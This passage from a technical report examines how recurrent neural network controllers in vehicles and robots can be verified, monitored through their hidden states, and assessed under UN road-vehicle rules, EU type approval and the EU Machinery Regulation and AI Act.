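A loose bound can make a safe controller look dangerous by including hidden states that no input history produces. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect in GRU controllers that steer an agent around obstacles on a grid. They recorded hidden states during training and trained a classifier to predict which ones can occur at each position. They then sampled a million hidden states at random, kept the 11% to 13% that the classifier accepted, and counted how many led to a collision.

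| Grid | GRU units | Unsafe share of all sampled states | Unsafe share of accepted states | Time for a more exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 23.9% | 1.4% | about 4 minutes |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 21.2% | 13.4% | about 18 minutes |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | 4.9% | 0.8% | unfinished after 45 minutes |

With the classifier, the sampling took less than 0.03 seconds. The more exact method, which bounds the network's functions with straight lines, was already impractical at 12 units.

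Marzari and Marchesini report 99% confidence and a margin of 2.6 percentage points for the largest grid, but the margin looks too narrow. The classifier misclassified 1.64% of its validation cases. At that rate, it could wrongly accept 16,400 of the million samples, about 13% of the states it accepted. Every accepted state also counts equally, however often it occurs, so 13.4% is not the probability of a crash.

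Sampling is a poor way to prove that a failure is extremely rare. By the paper's formula, estimating a failure rate to within one in a million at 99% confidence takes about 2.6 trillion samples, even with a perfect classifier.

### ReLiNet and stability by design

Engineers can also build the guarantee into the network before training. In 2023 Baier, Aspandi and Staab, in *ReLiNet*, proposed this for networks that predict how a machine will respond to a series of commands. An LSTM reads the commands $u$, and its hidden state determines two matrices, $A$ and $B$, at every step. A linear model then makes the prediction $y$:

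$$s(t) = A(t)\,s(t-1) + B(t)\,u(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,s(t)$$

The contribution of the command at step $k$ to the prediction at step $T$ is $C\,A(T)\cdots A(k+1)\,B(k)\,u(k)$. The prediction is exactly the sum of these contributions and that of the starting state. In one example, ReLiNet predicted an angle of 21.25° for the first joint of a robot arm. Of this, 16.3° was an offset and about 5° came from the six most recent sets of motor commands. The latest command to the joint's own motor added 11.6°, and other commands cancelled more than half of that.

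The explanation is faithful to the linear step, but it leaves out why the LSTM produced those matrices. If an unusual command makes the LSTM set $A$ to zero, the command erases everything the model had stored, yet its own contribution through $B$ may be zero. Relevance propagation has the same limitation when it assigns no relevance to gates.

Basic ReLiNet has no stability guarantee. A second version, StableReLiNet, restricts the matrices to the form

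$$A(t) = T^{-1} D(t)\,T$$

where $D(t)$ is diagonal with entries between −1 and 1, and $T$ is a fixed matrix that training sets. The shared $T$ is essential, because switching between two stable matrices can be unstable. For example, take

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each matrix has only zero eigenvalues, but alternating between them can multiply the state by four every two steps. A shared $T$ prevents this growth across successive matrices. StableReLiNet is therefore exponentially stable, meaning that without commands the size of $s$ after $t$ steps stays below $c\,\lambda^t$ times its starting size, for some constant $c$ and $\lambda$ below 1.

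The guarantee does not specify how fast the state fades. If an entry of $D$ stays at $\tanh(4)$, or 0.9993, its memory time is about 1,490 steps. The guarantee also covers only $s$, not the LSTM's hidden state. Baier and colleagues write that exponential stability makes the effect of any input decay, but the LSTM could behave like a latch, in which case one unusual command could change the matrices and every later prediction.

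The models were tested on a simulated ship and an industrial robot arm. The table shows the average error over 60 steps, which is a minute for the ship and six seconds for the arm. An error of 1 means one standard deviation of the output.

| Model | Ship, familiar conditions | Ship, unfamiliar conditions | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.208 | 0.354 | 0.409 |
| ReLiNet | 0.216 | 0.319 | 0.565 |
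| StableReLiNet | 0.220 | 0.369 | 0.548 |
| Simple linear baseline | 0.267 | 0.475 | 0.808 |

Baier and colleagues call ReLiNet competitive with the LSTM on all the datasets. That description is fair for the ship dataset, but on the robot arm dataset ReLiNet's error is 38% larger than the LSTM's and StableReLiNet's is 34% larger.

They also rebuilt each prediction from its explanation and measured the error. The error was zero for both versions of ReLiNet, as the design ensures. It was at least 7.6 standard deviations for explanations of the LSTM from LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around a single prediction. Despite its stability guarantee, StableReLiNet's explanations changed more than ReLiNet's on all three test sets when the team added noise to the inputs. A controller could use either version to plan its commands, but neither controls a machine itself.

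### Monitoring the hidden state

A monitor runs alongside the controller and raises an alarm when the hidden state looks unusual. A simple one stores hidden states $h_i$ from training or test drives and measures the distance to the nearest:

$$d(t) = \min_i \lVert h(t) - h_i \rVert$$

The nearest-state monitor raises an alarm when $d$ exceeds a chosen limit. A simpler monitor stores only the average of the recorded states and their spread around it, but this can be badly misleading when a network has several memories. The latch's state is usually near +0.859 or −0.859, which average to zero if both are equally common. The simpler monitor would then rate a state of zero as perfectly typical, although the latch passes through zero only when it flips. The nearest-state monitor would give that state a distance of about 0.86.

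Another type of monitor learns from failures. Engineers run the controller in a simulator until it crashes or falls, label the hidden states from the last second before each failure, and train a classifier to recognise them. The neuron that Wang and colleagues linked to flipping forwards in the two-legged runner suggests that such warning signs exist. However, they report average rewards, not how many falls the neuron would have predicted or how often it would have given a false alarm.

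A monitor that runs 50 checks a second makes 180,000 an hour. If one normal state in a thousand sets it off, it produces 180 false alarms an hour. Even the 99.99% accuracy that Marzari and Marchesini report for their classifier on the 8 × 8 grid would mean 18 errors an hour at this rate. Their classifier could not serve as a monitor without changes, because it needs the true state of the surroundings, which a robot in operation does not know.

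A useful test report would give the share of failures detected, the false alarms per hour and the warning time before each failure. Raising the alarm limit reduces false alarms, but the monitor then misses more failures or detects them later. Engineers should choose the limit using one set of drives and report results from another.

A monitor can also check the assumptions of a proof. If the latch is holding its upper value and every input stays within 0.1, the state cannot fall below 0.801. A disturbance of −0.3 takes the state from 0.859 to 0.757, below this bound, in one step but needs nine steps to flip the latch, so the monitor gives a warning of eight steps, or 0.16 seconds. A disturbance of −2 flips the latch at once and leaves no time to react. A genuine go signal has the same effect, so the monitor would need another way to distinguish it from a disturbance.

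The most dangerous failures may involve familiar hidden states. If a reflection sets the latch to Brake, the state settles at 0.859, as it does after a real stop signal. If the camera network misses a pedestrian, the hidden state carries no trace of them. In an LSTM, the monitor has to read the cell state as well as $h$.

Unfamiliar states may be harmless. The first drive in snow could set off the alarm repeatedly even though the car is driving well, and a driver who has heard many false alarms may ignore a real one.

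The machine also needs a safe response to an alarm. A car can usually slow down, but a walking robot in the middle of a step cannot safely switch off its motors. Resetting the hidden state is also risky, because it would erase the network's memory of, for example, a pedestrian who is still behind a van.

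## What road-vehicle rules require

Research papers on driving networks often claim, as Hasani and colleagues do, that self-driving cars and robots need explainability metrics before deployment. Whether this is good advice for engineers is a matter of judgement, but readers can check the rules to see whether the law requires such metrics.

Road-vehicle rules may require a manufacturer to explain the system to users, document its design for an authority, record data for investigators, or show by test that the vehicle drives safely. Each of these four duties could be mistaken for an explainability requirement, but a manufacturer could meet them all without measuring how interpretable its network is.

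### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Members voted twice on identical rules because countries belong to two agreements, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. Under the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, a manufacturer can sell a vehicle made in one member country in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted under a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects WP.29 documents, lists the rules as UN Regulation No. 185 (1958 agreement) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (1998 agreement).

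Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to do so within about a month, while the secretary of the working party behind the rules told AFP he expected January 2027. The later date is consistent with the timing of UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, which is dated 24 June 2020 and entered into force on 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). Manufacturers therefore probably cannot obtain approval under Regulation No. 185 yet.

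The new rules require an audited safety management system, a company's procedures for keeping the driving system safe from design to retirement. Manufacturers must also present a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes this case as claims, arguments and evidence that the authority reviews. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must validate the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, then monitor it after sale.

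The co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March 2026 that the draft UN rules for automated vehicles depended more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, also notes that the draft relied on this kind of assurance rather than on stated performance metrics. A pass mark for explainability would not fit that approach, and none of these accounts mentions one. Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the regulation technology neutral, which suggests that it places no special requirements on recurrent networks.

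UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments to UN Regulation No. 157* (2022) summarises a plan to raise the maximum speed to 130 km/h and add provisions on lane changes, emergency vehicles and data collection. The amended version took effect on 4 January 2023, according to the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157*. Regulation No. 171 covers driver assistance and leaves responsibility with the driver, according to its text on EUR-Lex. The same recurrent network could therefore fall under different rules depending on whether a person has to supervise it.

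### EU type approval

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers fully automated vehicles in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two points, or in automated valet parking. A small-series scheme limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added requirements for valet parking, including a top speed of 30 km/h, so that it could be the first use exempt from the registration limit.

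The table sorts the main UN and EU duties. The UN entry on users comes from *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, by the FIA, the international motoring federation.

| Duty | UN rules of 2026 | EU regulation of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Explain to users | Guidance on how the system works, its limits and safe use | Operating manual with functions, restrictions and what to do in a failure |
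| Document the design | Safety management system and safety case | Architecture, inputs, outputs, decision-making and hazard analysis |
| Record data | On-board data storage system | 17 kinds of event, with time, place and, as appropriate, reason |
| Show safe behaviour | Simulation, track and road tests | Track and road tests, supported by simulation |

The EU duties to users concern the system in general. The vehicle must signal a major failure or an intended emergency stop, but the manufacturer does not have to explain an ordinary braking decision to passengers.

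The documentation duties come closest to requiring explainability. The manufacturer must list every input variable, give its working range and describe how it affects the system's behaviour. It must also outline the software architecture, describe how the system makes decisions and provide evidence of how the manufacturer arrived at the system's logic.

For a recurrent controller such as the one-unit brake latch, a manufacturer could describe the effect of every current input and still leave the memory out of the description. Another clause requires documentation of data processing if the system uses continuous learning algorithms, but it might not apply to a controller like *RAPTOR*, which adapts in flight without changing its weights.

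The approval authority makes spot checks to establish that the safety argument is "understandable and logical". This standard applies to the argument, so engineers could write a clear one for a network that nobody understands. The fault tests don't examine the network's internal workings either. To simulate an internal failure, the tester applies false signals at the output of a unit, the smallest component that the analysis treats as a single thing. If that unit is the computer running the network, the test can reproduce a wrong steering command without showing which hidden state could cause it.

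Neither the performance requirements nor the rules on documenting the safety concept include a numerical explainability score or require the manufacturer to report what a network's internal state stores. They do include numbers for behaviour, such as the indicative overall limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation given in a footnote, though the manufacturer may justify another measure. To demonstrate that rate at 95% confidence by driving alone, a fleet would need about 30 million hours without a death, which would take a thousand vehicles running day and night more than three years. Much of the safety argument before approval must therefore rest on other evidence, which could include evidence about the hidden state.

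The regulation also covers cases like the pedestrian behind the parked van. In town, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If the pedestrian was obstructed, the vehicle only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. Braking at 6 m/s² does that in about 0.9 seconds, so a controller with no memory could meet the requirement if it saw the person emerge about a second before impact. A more general clause requires the vehicle to anticipate obstructed pedestrians, which memory would help with, but lets the manufacturer choose the method.

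### What investigators would have

The EU regulation requires a record whenever the system starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or reaches any of 15 other kinds of event. The record includes the "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate", which is the nearest thing to an explanation of a single decision that the regulation requires. But the regulation does not define what counts as a sufficient reason. "Obstacle detected" might satisfy it even if the obstacle had disappeared from view two seconds earlier and the car was braking from memory. The timestamp only has to be accurate to one second, and a controller running at 50 Hz updates 50 times in that period.

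GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises recommendations that the UN data storage system record vehicle movements and sensor information around a triggering event such as a collision. It also lists a correction to the draft annex that makes camera images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it.

Investigators could feed these images back into a recurrent controller, starting with its hidden state at zero. The seven seconds before the trigger contain 350 updates. If a unit keeps 99% of its value at each update, only 3% of what it held before the recording remains at the trigger, and the replay is probably close to what happened. If it keeps 99.9%, 70% remains. A latch that flipped ten minutes earlier would hold its full value in the real car but start at zero in the replay, so the replay could show the car driving on when the real car braked.

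Recording the hidden state would solve this and require little storage. The states of a 19-neuron network over 14 seconds, at four bytes per neuron, would take up about 53 kilobytes. Those of a 64-unit LSTM, including the cell state, would take up about 360 kilobytes. Investigators would also need the exact weights. The EU regulation partly provides for this by requiring each record to identify the software version in use.

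### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

Companies began deploying robotaxis before the global rules were in place. AFP, citing the International Energy Agency, puts the private robotaxi fleets of the United States and China at 8,000 vehicles in 2025, more than double the year before.

The United States voted for the rules in June, but that vote does not by itself bind American manufacturers. In its request for comments, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the road-safety agency NHTSA explains that each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of a regulation. A member that decides it cannot do so notifies WP.29 of the reason. NHTSA's outline of the draft covers driving performance, interaction with users, safety management, testing, the safety case and monitoring, but includes no explainability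 metric. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) reviews how 81 existing safety standards apply to automated and other novel vehicles.

The United Kingdom also supported the UN rules. In September 2026, it joined Germany in proposing changes to how Regulation No. 157 handles continued compliance with safety management, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A project described in TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* is helping to specify a dataset that regulators could use to check whether a manufacturer's safety claims hold on the road. One example is the timing of control transitions, which shows whether the person or the system was responsible at a given moment. Investigators can use this data to check behaviour without knowing how the network works.

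China is preparing a mandatory national standard. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported in June that the industry ministry was speeding up work on it. On the same day, *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reported that the standard had been drafted and was going through approval. Both reports describe more detailed safety requirements for different levels of automation, along with user training and information to prevent misuse. The second also mentions standardised test scenarios. Neither mentions scores for a network's interpretability.

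### Guidance and standards that may change this

According to a proposal for a WP.29 working group, approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI features with safety-critical functions (GlobalAutoRegs, *AI*). The group was to review existing standards and research, then write guidance on best practice. WP.29 adopted its terms of reference in June 2025 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Artificial intelligence in vehicles*, 2025). Earlier draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs recommended validating AI systems before deployment and requiring a new certification before a software update significantly changes a certified function.

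WP.29 also plans at least two rounds of amendments to the new driving rules, with final proposals due by January 2029. In the meantime, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes draft advice on what counts as evidence under the rules. Such advice could include hidden-state tests long before a regulation required them.

Among industry standards, ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended function, ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers safety cases. Like ISO 21448, the EU regulation's definition of operational safety covers hazards that arise even though no part has failed. The definition includes a false or missed detection as an example. A reflection that flips a controller's memory would also be such a hazard, since the camera, computer and brakes would all be working as built.

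### An illustration with a lane-keeping controller

This hypothetical example illustrates how hidden-state evidence could fit into a safety case. A recurrent network keeps a shuttle in its lane and sets its speed, updating 50 times a second. The passengers sit and wear seat belts, and the manufacturer seeks EU approval for a fixed route.

One claim in its safety case is that the shuttle brakes in time when another vehicle cuts in. The EU regulation gives the shortest time to collision at which the shuttle must still avoid a crash, and its table of values follows

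$$T = \frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here $v$ is the difference in speed, $\beta$ is the maximum deceleration of 6 m/s², $\rho$ is the 0.1 seconds allowed for starting to brake, and $\tau$ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, $T$ is 1.64 seconds.

At 50 updates a second, the allowance $\rho$ is only five updates, which must also cover sensing and computing. A leaky hidden unit that keeps 90% of its old value at each update takes 0.44 seconds to settle. If braking started only then, a cut-in at the 1.64-second limit would end in a collision at about 30 km/h. Engineers can therefore use the settling time to find that a design is too slow before they test it with an obstacle. A short settling time is evidence that the network's share of the delay is acceptable, but not the whole system's, and only if engineers measure it in the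 whole network with realistic cut-ins. The regulation applies the limit only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, which helps a little because a well-trained network could start preparing its hidden state during those 36 updates.

Another claim is that the shuttle returns to its normal lane position after roadworks. During the roadworks, temporary markings shift the lane half a metre to the right, and a latch in the hidden state stores the shift. The engineers search for fixed points using the input the network receives on an ordinary road. If they find two stable points, one with the shift and one without, the claim is in doubt, because the shuttle can keep driving half a metre off-centre until a signal clears the latch. A dirty "end of roadworks" sign might produce too weak a signal to clear it.

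If the search found only one stable point, the engineers would need a proof of contraction or an exact search to rule out others. They would also have to drive the shuttle through roadworks in simulation and on a track.

The last claim concerns the loss of the camera. If a failure prevents the system from driving, the regulation requires a stop, normally with braking of no more than 4 m/s². From 50 km/h, stopping takes at least 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. If the shuttle has no second camera, the network must steer from memory for 174 updates.

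Suppose the lane curves with a radius of 100 metres and a hidden unit stores the curvature, keeping 99% of it at each update. By the time the shuttle stops, the unit holds 17% of the original value. If the steering follows the stored value exactly, the shuttle ends up about 0.8 metres off its path. A vehicle two metres wide has 0.75 metres of clearance on each side of a 3.5-metre lane, so it would stop just over the line. With no memory, the shuttle would drive straight and end up 2.9 metres off its path. The engineers could compare the real network with this estimate by doing paired runs, one with the camera working and one without.

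The regulation allows the shuttle to move off again once self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. Checking that the camera works does not check the hidden state, which may still hold values from before the failure. Resetting the hidden state to zero removes those values, but the curvature unit then needs 230 updates, or 4.6 seconds, to get within 10% of its proper value. The manufacturer could make the shuttle wait that long with its camera on before moving, and use the measured recovery time to justify the delay. Waiting would not restore a lost memory of a pedestrian the camera cannot see, so the safety case would need a separate argument that the shuttle can safely move off past anything that could hide a person.

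## What robot and machinery rules require

From 20 January 2027, manufacturers who sell factory and warehouse robots in the EU will have to follow *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a directive from 2006. It goes further than the EU's road-vehicle rules by requiring some machines to communicate what they are going to do and why.

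The regulation excludes motor vehicles and means of transport by air, but not machinery mounted on them. It also excludes military machines and machines specially built for temporary research use in laboratories. Aeronautical products, parts and equipment are excluded insofar as EU aviation law covers the same safety requirements.

### How the AI Act reaches robots

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how these requirements apply to robots. This amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a list of products whose own sector laws must incorporate them. The European Commission must now add matching rules to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation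 2023/1230*, a robot manufacturer should then in principle need no separate assessment under the AI Act.

The table shows how the high-risk requirements reach different machines.

| Machine | Route | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Factory arm or warehouse humanoid | Additions to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Drone | Aviation rules, which must take the requirements into account | When the Commission adopts such rules |
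| Car | Vehicle law | "In due course" |
| Robot that counts as a medical device | The AI Act itself | 2 August 2028 |

The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply to robots without the AI Act's requirements for about a year and a half, unless the Commission acts sooner. The Omnibus also set a date of 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as biometric identification.

### When a controller is a safety component

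The two laws define a safety component differently. Under the Machinery Regulation, the component must fulfil a safety function and the manufacturer must sell it separately. The walking controller of a humanoid robot comes built in, so it does not meet this definition.

The AI Act's definition of a safety component, as amended by the Omnibus, also includes any component whose failure endangers health and safety. A heavy robot could injure someone by falling on them, so the same walking controller probably qualifies. The amendment excludes systems used solely for performance or convenience, but not if their failure would endanger people, so the manufacturer could not avoid the definition by describing the controller as a performance feature.

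A safety component is high-risk only if the product also requires third-party assessment. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, such assessment is compulsory for six categories of machinery. One covers machines with built-in systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". Whether a machine belongs in this category therefore depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which the Machinery Regulation does not define.

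Intertek (2025), a certification company, describes a dispute over whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale or also those whose training ends before sale. Intertek suggests that the term covers more than many technologists would assume, but it sells certification and so has an interest in a broad reading. The regulation's section on risk assessment refers to hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour that the manufacturer can foresee at the time of sale. This wording suggests that the evolution happens after sale, which favours the narrow reading.

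Recurrent controllers complicate the narrow reading. A ground robot's controller could adapt as *RAPTOR* does, by changing only its hidden state, so its behaviour would change after sale. An authority would probably call such a controller fixed if it looked only at the weights, but might call it self-evolving if it looked at behaviour. The Commission's guide to the regulation may eventually help, but according to IBF Solutions the published parts are draft chapters that may still change.

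### Leaving safety to a conventional function

A manufacturer can often avoid relying on the learned controller for safety. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that helps carry out a protective measure against a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. Suppose a recurrent controller moves a gripping arm inside a fence, and a switch on the gate cuts the power when the gate opens. The switch performs the safety function. If the arm cannot throw anything over the fence, an assessor needs evidence that the switch works, but hardly any about the controller's hidden state.

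Autonomous mobile machines must work in an enclosed zone, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. A wheeled robot can use a laser scanner to trigger its brakes, so a conventional device again provides most of the protection.

A safe stop is harder for a humanoid because it falls over if it cuts power to its legs. If a robot modelled as a single mass 0.9 metres above its feet is already leaning by 5 degrees when its motors go limp, it reaches 45 degrees about 0.9 seconds later. The regulation requires self-propelled machines to slow down and stop safely under all the load, speed, ground and slope conditions that the manufacturer allows. If only the learned controller can bring the robot to a stable stance, it is hard to argue that the controller has no safety function. Agility Robotics would find that especially hard to argue for Digit,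 because the company describes the robot's LSTM as a safety layer.

The manufacturer could instead keep people out of range. A robot 1.75 metres tall that walks at 1 metre per second could hit someone about 2.7 metres ahead if it fell as in the example. A scanner could trigger the robot to slow to a safe stop well before anyone came that close, but then the robot could not work alongside people or hand them things.

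### Explaining actions to people

Where "relevant", machines with intended self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy must communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, including, for example, the reasons for them. This is the closest that the machinery and road-vehicle rules come to requiring explanations of individual decisions. The regulation sets no minimum score for the quality of the explanation and does not require it to match the network's computation.

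The explanation will probably come from a planner above the recurrent controller. The planner can report that the robot is turning left to go round a pallet, but the walking controller may only set the next joint commands, which it replaces 20 milliseconds later. If the robot suddenly steps sideways because the controller's hidden state contains a wrong estimate of friction, the planner's message about the pallet would be clear but would not give the real cause of the step.

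The AI Act has a related requirement that high-risk systems be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a warehouse operator. A walking controller outputs a stream of motor commands, which no warehouse operator would read. The operator would benefit more from knowing the heaviest load the robot can carry on a wet floor, which the manufacturer can find through tests without examining the network's internals.

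Article 14 concerns human oversight, and Article 15 concerns accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A person cannot oversee 50 motor commands a second, or catch the falling robot in the 0.9 seconds available. Human overseers therefore have to set tasks and limits, and stop the robot before it gets into difficulty. The Machinery Regulation already takes this approach for autonomous mobile machines. Where remote supervision is relevant, the supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations, including impending ones. A hidden-state monitor could contribute to these alerts, but only an automatic response could use a warning that comes a fraction of a second ahead.

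### Records and source code

For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the Machinery Regulation requires software-based safety systems to record data on their safety-related decision-making. The data must be kept for one year so that an authority can check that the machine complies with the rules. The regulation does not specify whether the data must include the hidden state.

A manufacturer could feasibly include the hidden state in the log, since a 128-cell LSTM running continuously at 50 steps a second would produce only about 1.6 terabytes a year. As with accident records, the log would be of limited use without the exact weights. The authority would also need some evidence of what the hidden units do.

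An authority can also request the source code or programming logic of safety-related software if it needs them to check the machine. The regulation defines source code as code in a programming language that is "unambiguous and understandable to humans". The program that runs a recurrent network easily meets this definition, because it consists of a few multiplications and simple functions. But the same program can make a robot walk well or fall over, depending on the weights. An authority that wants to understand the logic of a learned controller would need the weights and some of the analyses in this report, such as a list of fixed points or an extracted state machine.

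For machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the manufacturer must also describe, where appropriate, the capabilities and limits of the system, the data, and the development, testing and validation processes. Hidden-state experiments would fit well in this description.

### What standards add

Robot manufacturers also work with technical standards, including the revised ISO 10218 for industrial robots and IEEE 7001 for transparency. ISO and IEC have guidance on functional safety in systems that use AI and on explainability.

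Under EU law, a machine that follows a listed harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may choose another method but must then describe it in the technical documentation. A robot that meets a transparency standard therefore gets this presumption only if the EU has listed the standard and it covers the requirement in question.

Harmonised standards for AI are late, and the Omnibus gives this as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. It also allows robot manufacturers to rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act until the EU has standards for AI in machinery. The AI Act standards will have to suit many kinds of product, so they may well contain little about hidden state that carries over between motor commands.

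### Explanations for developers and for drone operators

In its work on machine learning, the European aviation regulator EASA distinguishes explanations for developers from explanations for operators. This is useful for any recurrent controller because the two groups have different questions and different amounts of time.

A drone's controller can store the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio in its hidden state, as *RAPTOR* does. A developer would want to know how accurately a probe can read the ratio, how quickly the stored value adjusts to a new payload and whether changing it alters the motor commands. An operator needs to know what the drone can still do, such as how far it can tilt at full thrust without losing height. The limit is 60 degrees at a ratio of 2, and it falls to 44 degrees if a heavier payload lowers the ratio to 1.4. The drone could display this limit without the operator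 needing to know that it came from a hidden state.

A probe error would then be a safety problem. If the probe read 1.6 instead of 1.4, the display would allow a tilt of 51 degrees. At that angle the drone would accelerate downwards at about 1.2 m/s², even at full thrust. A developer who sees an odd value can repeat the measurement, but an operator in flight may trust it. Probes for operators therefore need stricter tests than probes for research, including tests with payloads outside the training range.

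### Contact and changing loads

Robot controllers have to react to physical contact, which can quickly change the forces on a machine. For example, a gripper might close on a stiff object at 0.1 metres per second, with the force rising by 10 newtons for each further millimetre of movement. At 50 updates a second, the force rises by 20 newtons per update. If the gripper keeps closing until a hidden unit has settled, the force reaches 80 newtons when the unit takes 4 updates to settle, and 440 newtons, which could crush a hand, when it takes 22. The regulation requires manufacturers to prevent dangerous contact with moving parts, so settling time is relevant evidence for a gripper that works near people, although a conventional force limit in the motor would be simpler to defend.

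A load can also change while the robot is holding it. The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to prevent a held object from falling. Suppose a gripper holds a 1-kilogram bin, and the controller sets the grip to support 1.5 times the weight stored in a hidden unit. Another machine then drops a 9-kilogram part into the bin. If the unit keeps 90% of its old value at each update and takes the rest from the new weight, the grip takes ten updates, or 0.2 seconds, to become strong enough. By then the bin has slipped about 10 centimetres and is still moving, so it may well fall. A test that began with the full bin in a firm grip would not show the problem.

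### Training in simulation

Many of these controllers learn in a simulator because a real robot would break too often. The hidden states in the training data therefore come from simulated contacts, sensors and delays. On the real machine, a small difference in any of these can lead the network into states it never visited in training. The delayed velocity signal that made simulated *RAPTOR* drones bob is one such difference.

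An engineer can check for this by comparing hidden states from the real robot with simulated ones, using the same distance as a nearest-state monitor. Large distances would mean that a fixed-point search or ablation done in simulation might not apply to the machine on sale. Small distances would be reassuring but would not prove that similar states lead to similar results on a real floor.

### Resetting the memory

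Under the regulation, interrupting or restoring power or communications must not lead to a hazardous situation. A brief loss of power can reset a controller's hidden state to zero in the middle of a task. In the bin example, this would erase the controller's record of the weight, and the gripper would loosen and drop the bin as soon as the power returned.

The designer could fit fingers that lock when power fails and release them only after the hidden state has recovered. With a 10-kilogram load, the unit takes 11 updates from zero, or 0.22 seconds, to make the grip strong enough. This design works only if a sensor still measures the weight while the fingers are locked. If the network normally infers the weight from how the arm moves, the locked arm provides no information, and waiting longer would not help.

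Restoring a saved hidden state avoids the wait, but the state may be out of date if someone has emptied the bin in the meantime. Similarly, a state saved during a walking robot's left step is wrong if the robot restarts on its right foot. The drone's recovery after a mid-air reset is encouraging, but the manufacturer of a walking robot would need to test resets throughout the stride, with different loads and on different ground.

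The regulation also requires that a machine's "parameters" not change in an uncontrolled way if this could create a hazard, but it does not define "parameters". If an authority decided that the term included the hidden state, the manufacturer would have to show that the hidden state, which changes 50 times a second, always stays under control. The most direct way to show this would be to prove bounds on its values.

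### Matching evidence to requirements

The table lists evidence that a manufacturer could offer for a recurrent walking or gripping controller. Some of the requirements apply only to machines with self-evolving behaviour.

| Requirement | Hidden-state evidence | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stop safely with every permitted load and surface | Recovery from pushes at different moments in the stride; ablation of memory cells | Tests on real robots and many separately trained controllers |
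| Stay within the defined task and movement space | Reachable sets for the controller and the machine together | Proofs for networks with more than a handful of units and for long periods |
| Keep hold of the load | Settling time after a change in weight; editing the stored weight | Published tests on grippers in closed loop |
| Remain safe after a power interruption | Resets during operation | Coverage of every stage of a stride or grip |
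| Prevent logic errors from creating hazards | Fixed-point searches; searches for counterexamples | A complete list of attractors in a large network |
| Record safety-related decisions | A log of the full hidden state | Verified meanings for most of the numbers |
| Tell operators what the machine will do and why | Decoded quantities such as weight or friction | A method that turns them into a faithful account of a plan |

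Evidence for one row may be useless for another. For example, a reachable set could show that an arm stays inside its workspace but not why it moves. A decoded weight could help explain the movement, but it would not establish any limit on where the arm can go.

The manufacturer must also be able to correct machines with self-evolving behaviour at all times, to keep them safe. An engineer who finds a dangerous latch in a walking controller can silence the units involved, but the same units may help the robot recover from a push. Retraining may remove the latch, but it can also move all the other fixed points and create new ones. If a third party has approved the design, the manufacturer must report any modification that may affect whether the design still meets the requirements. The new weights would also need new hidden-state tests.
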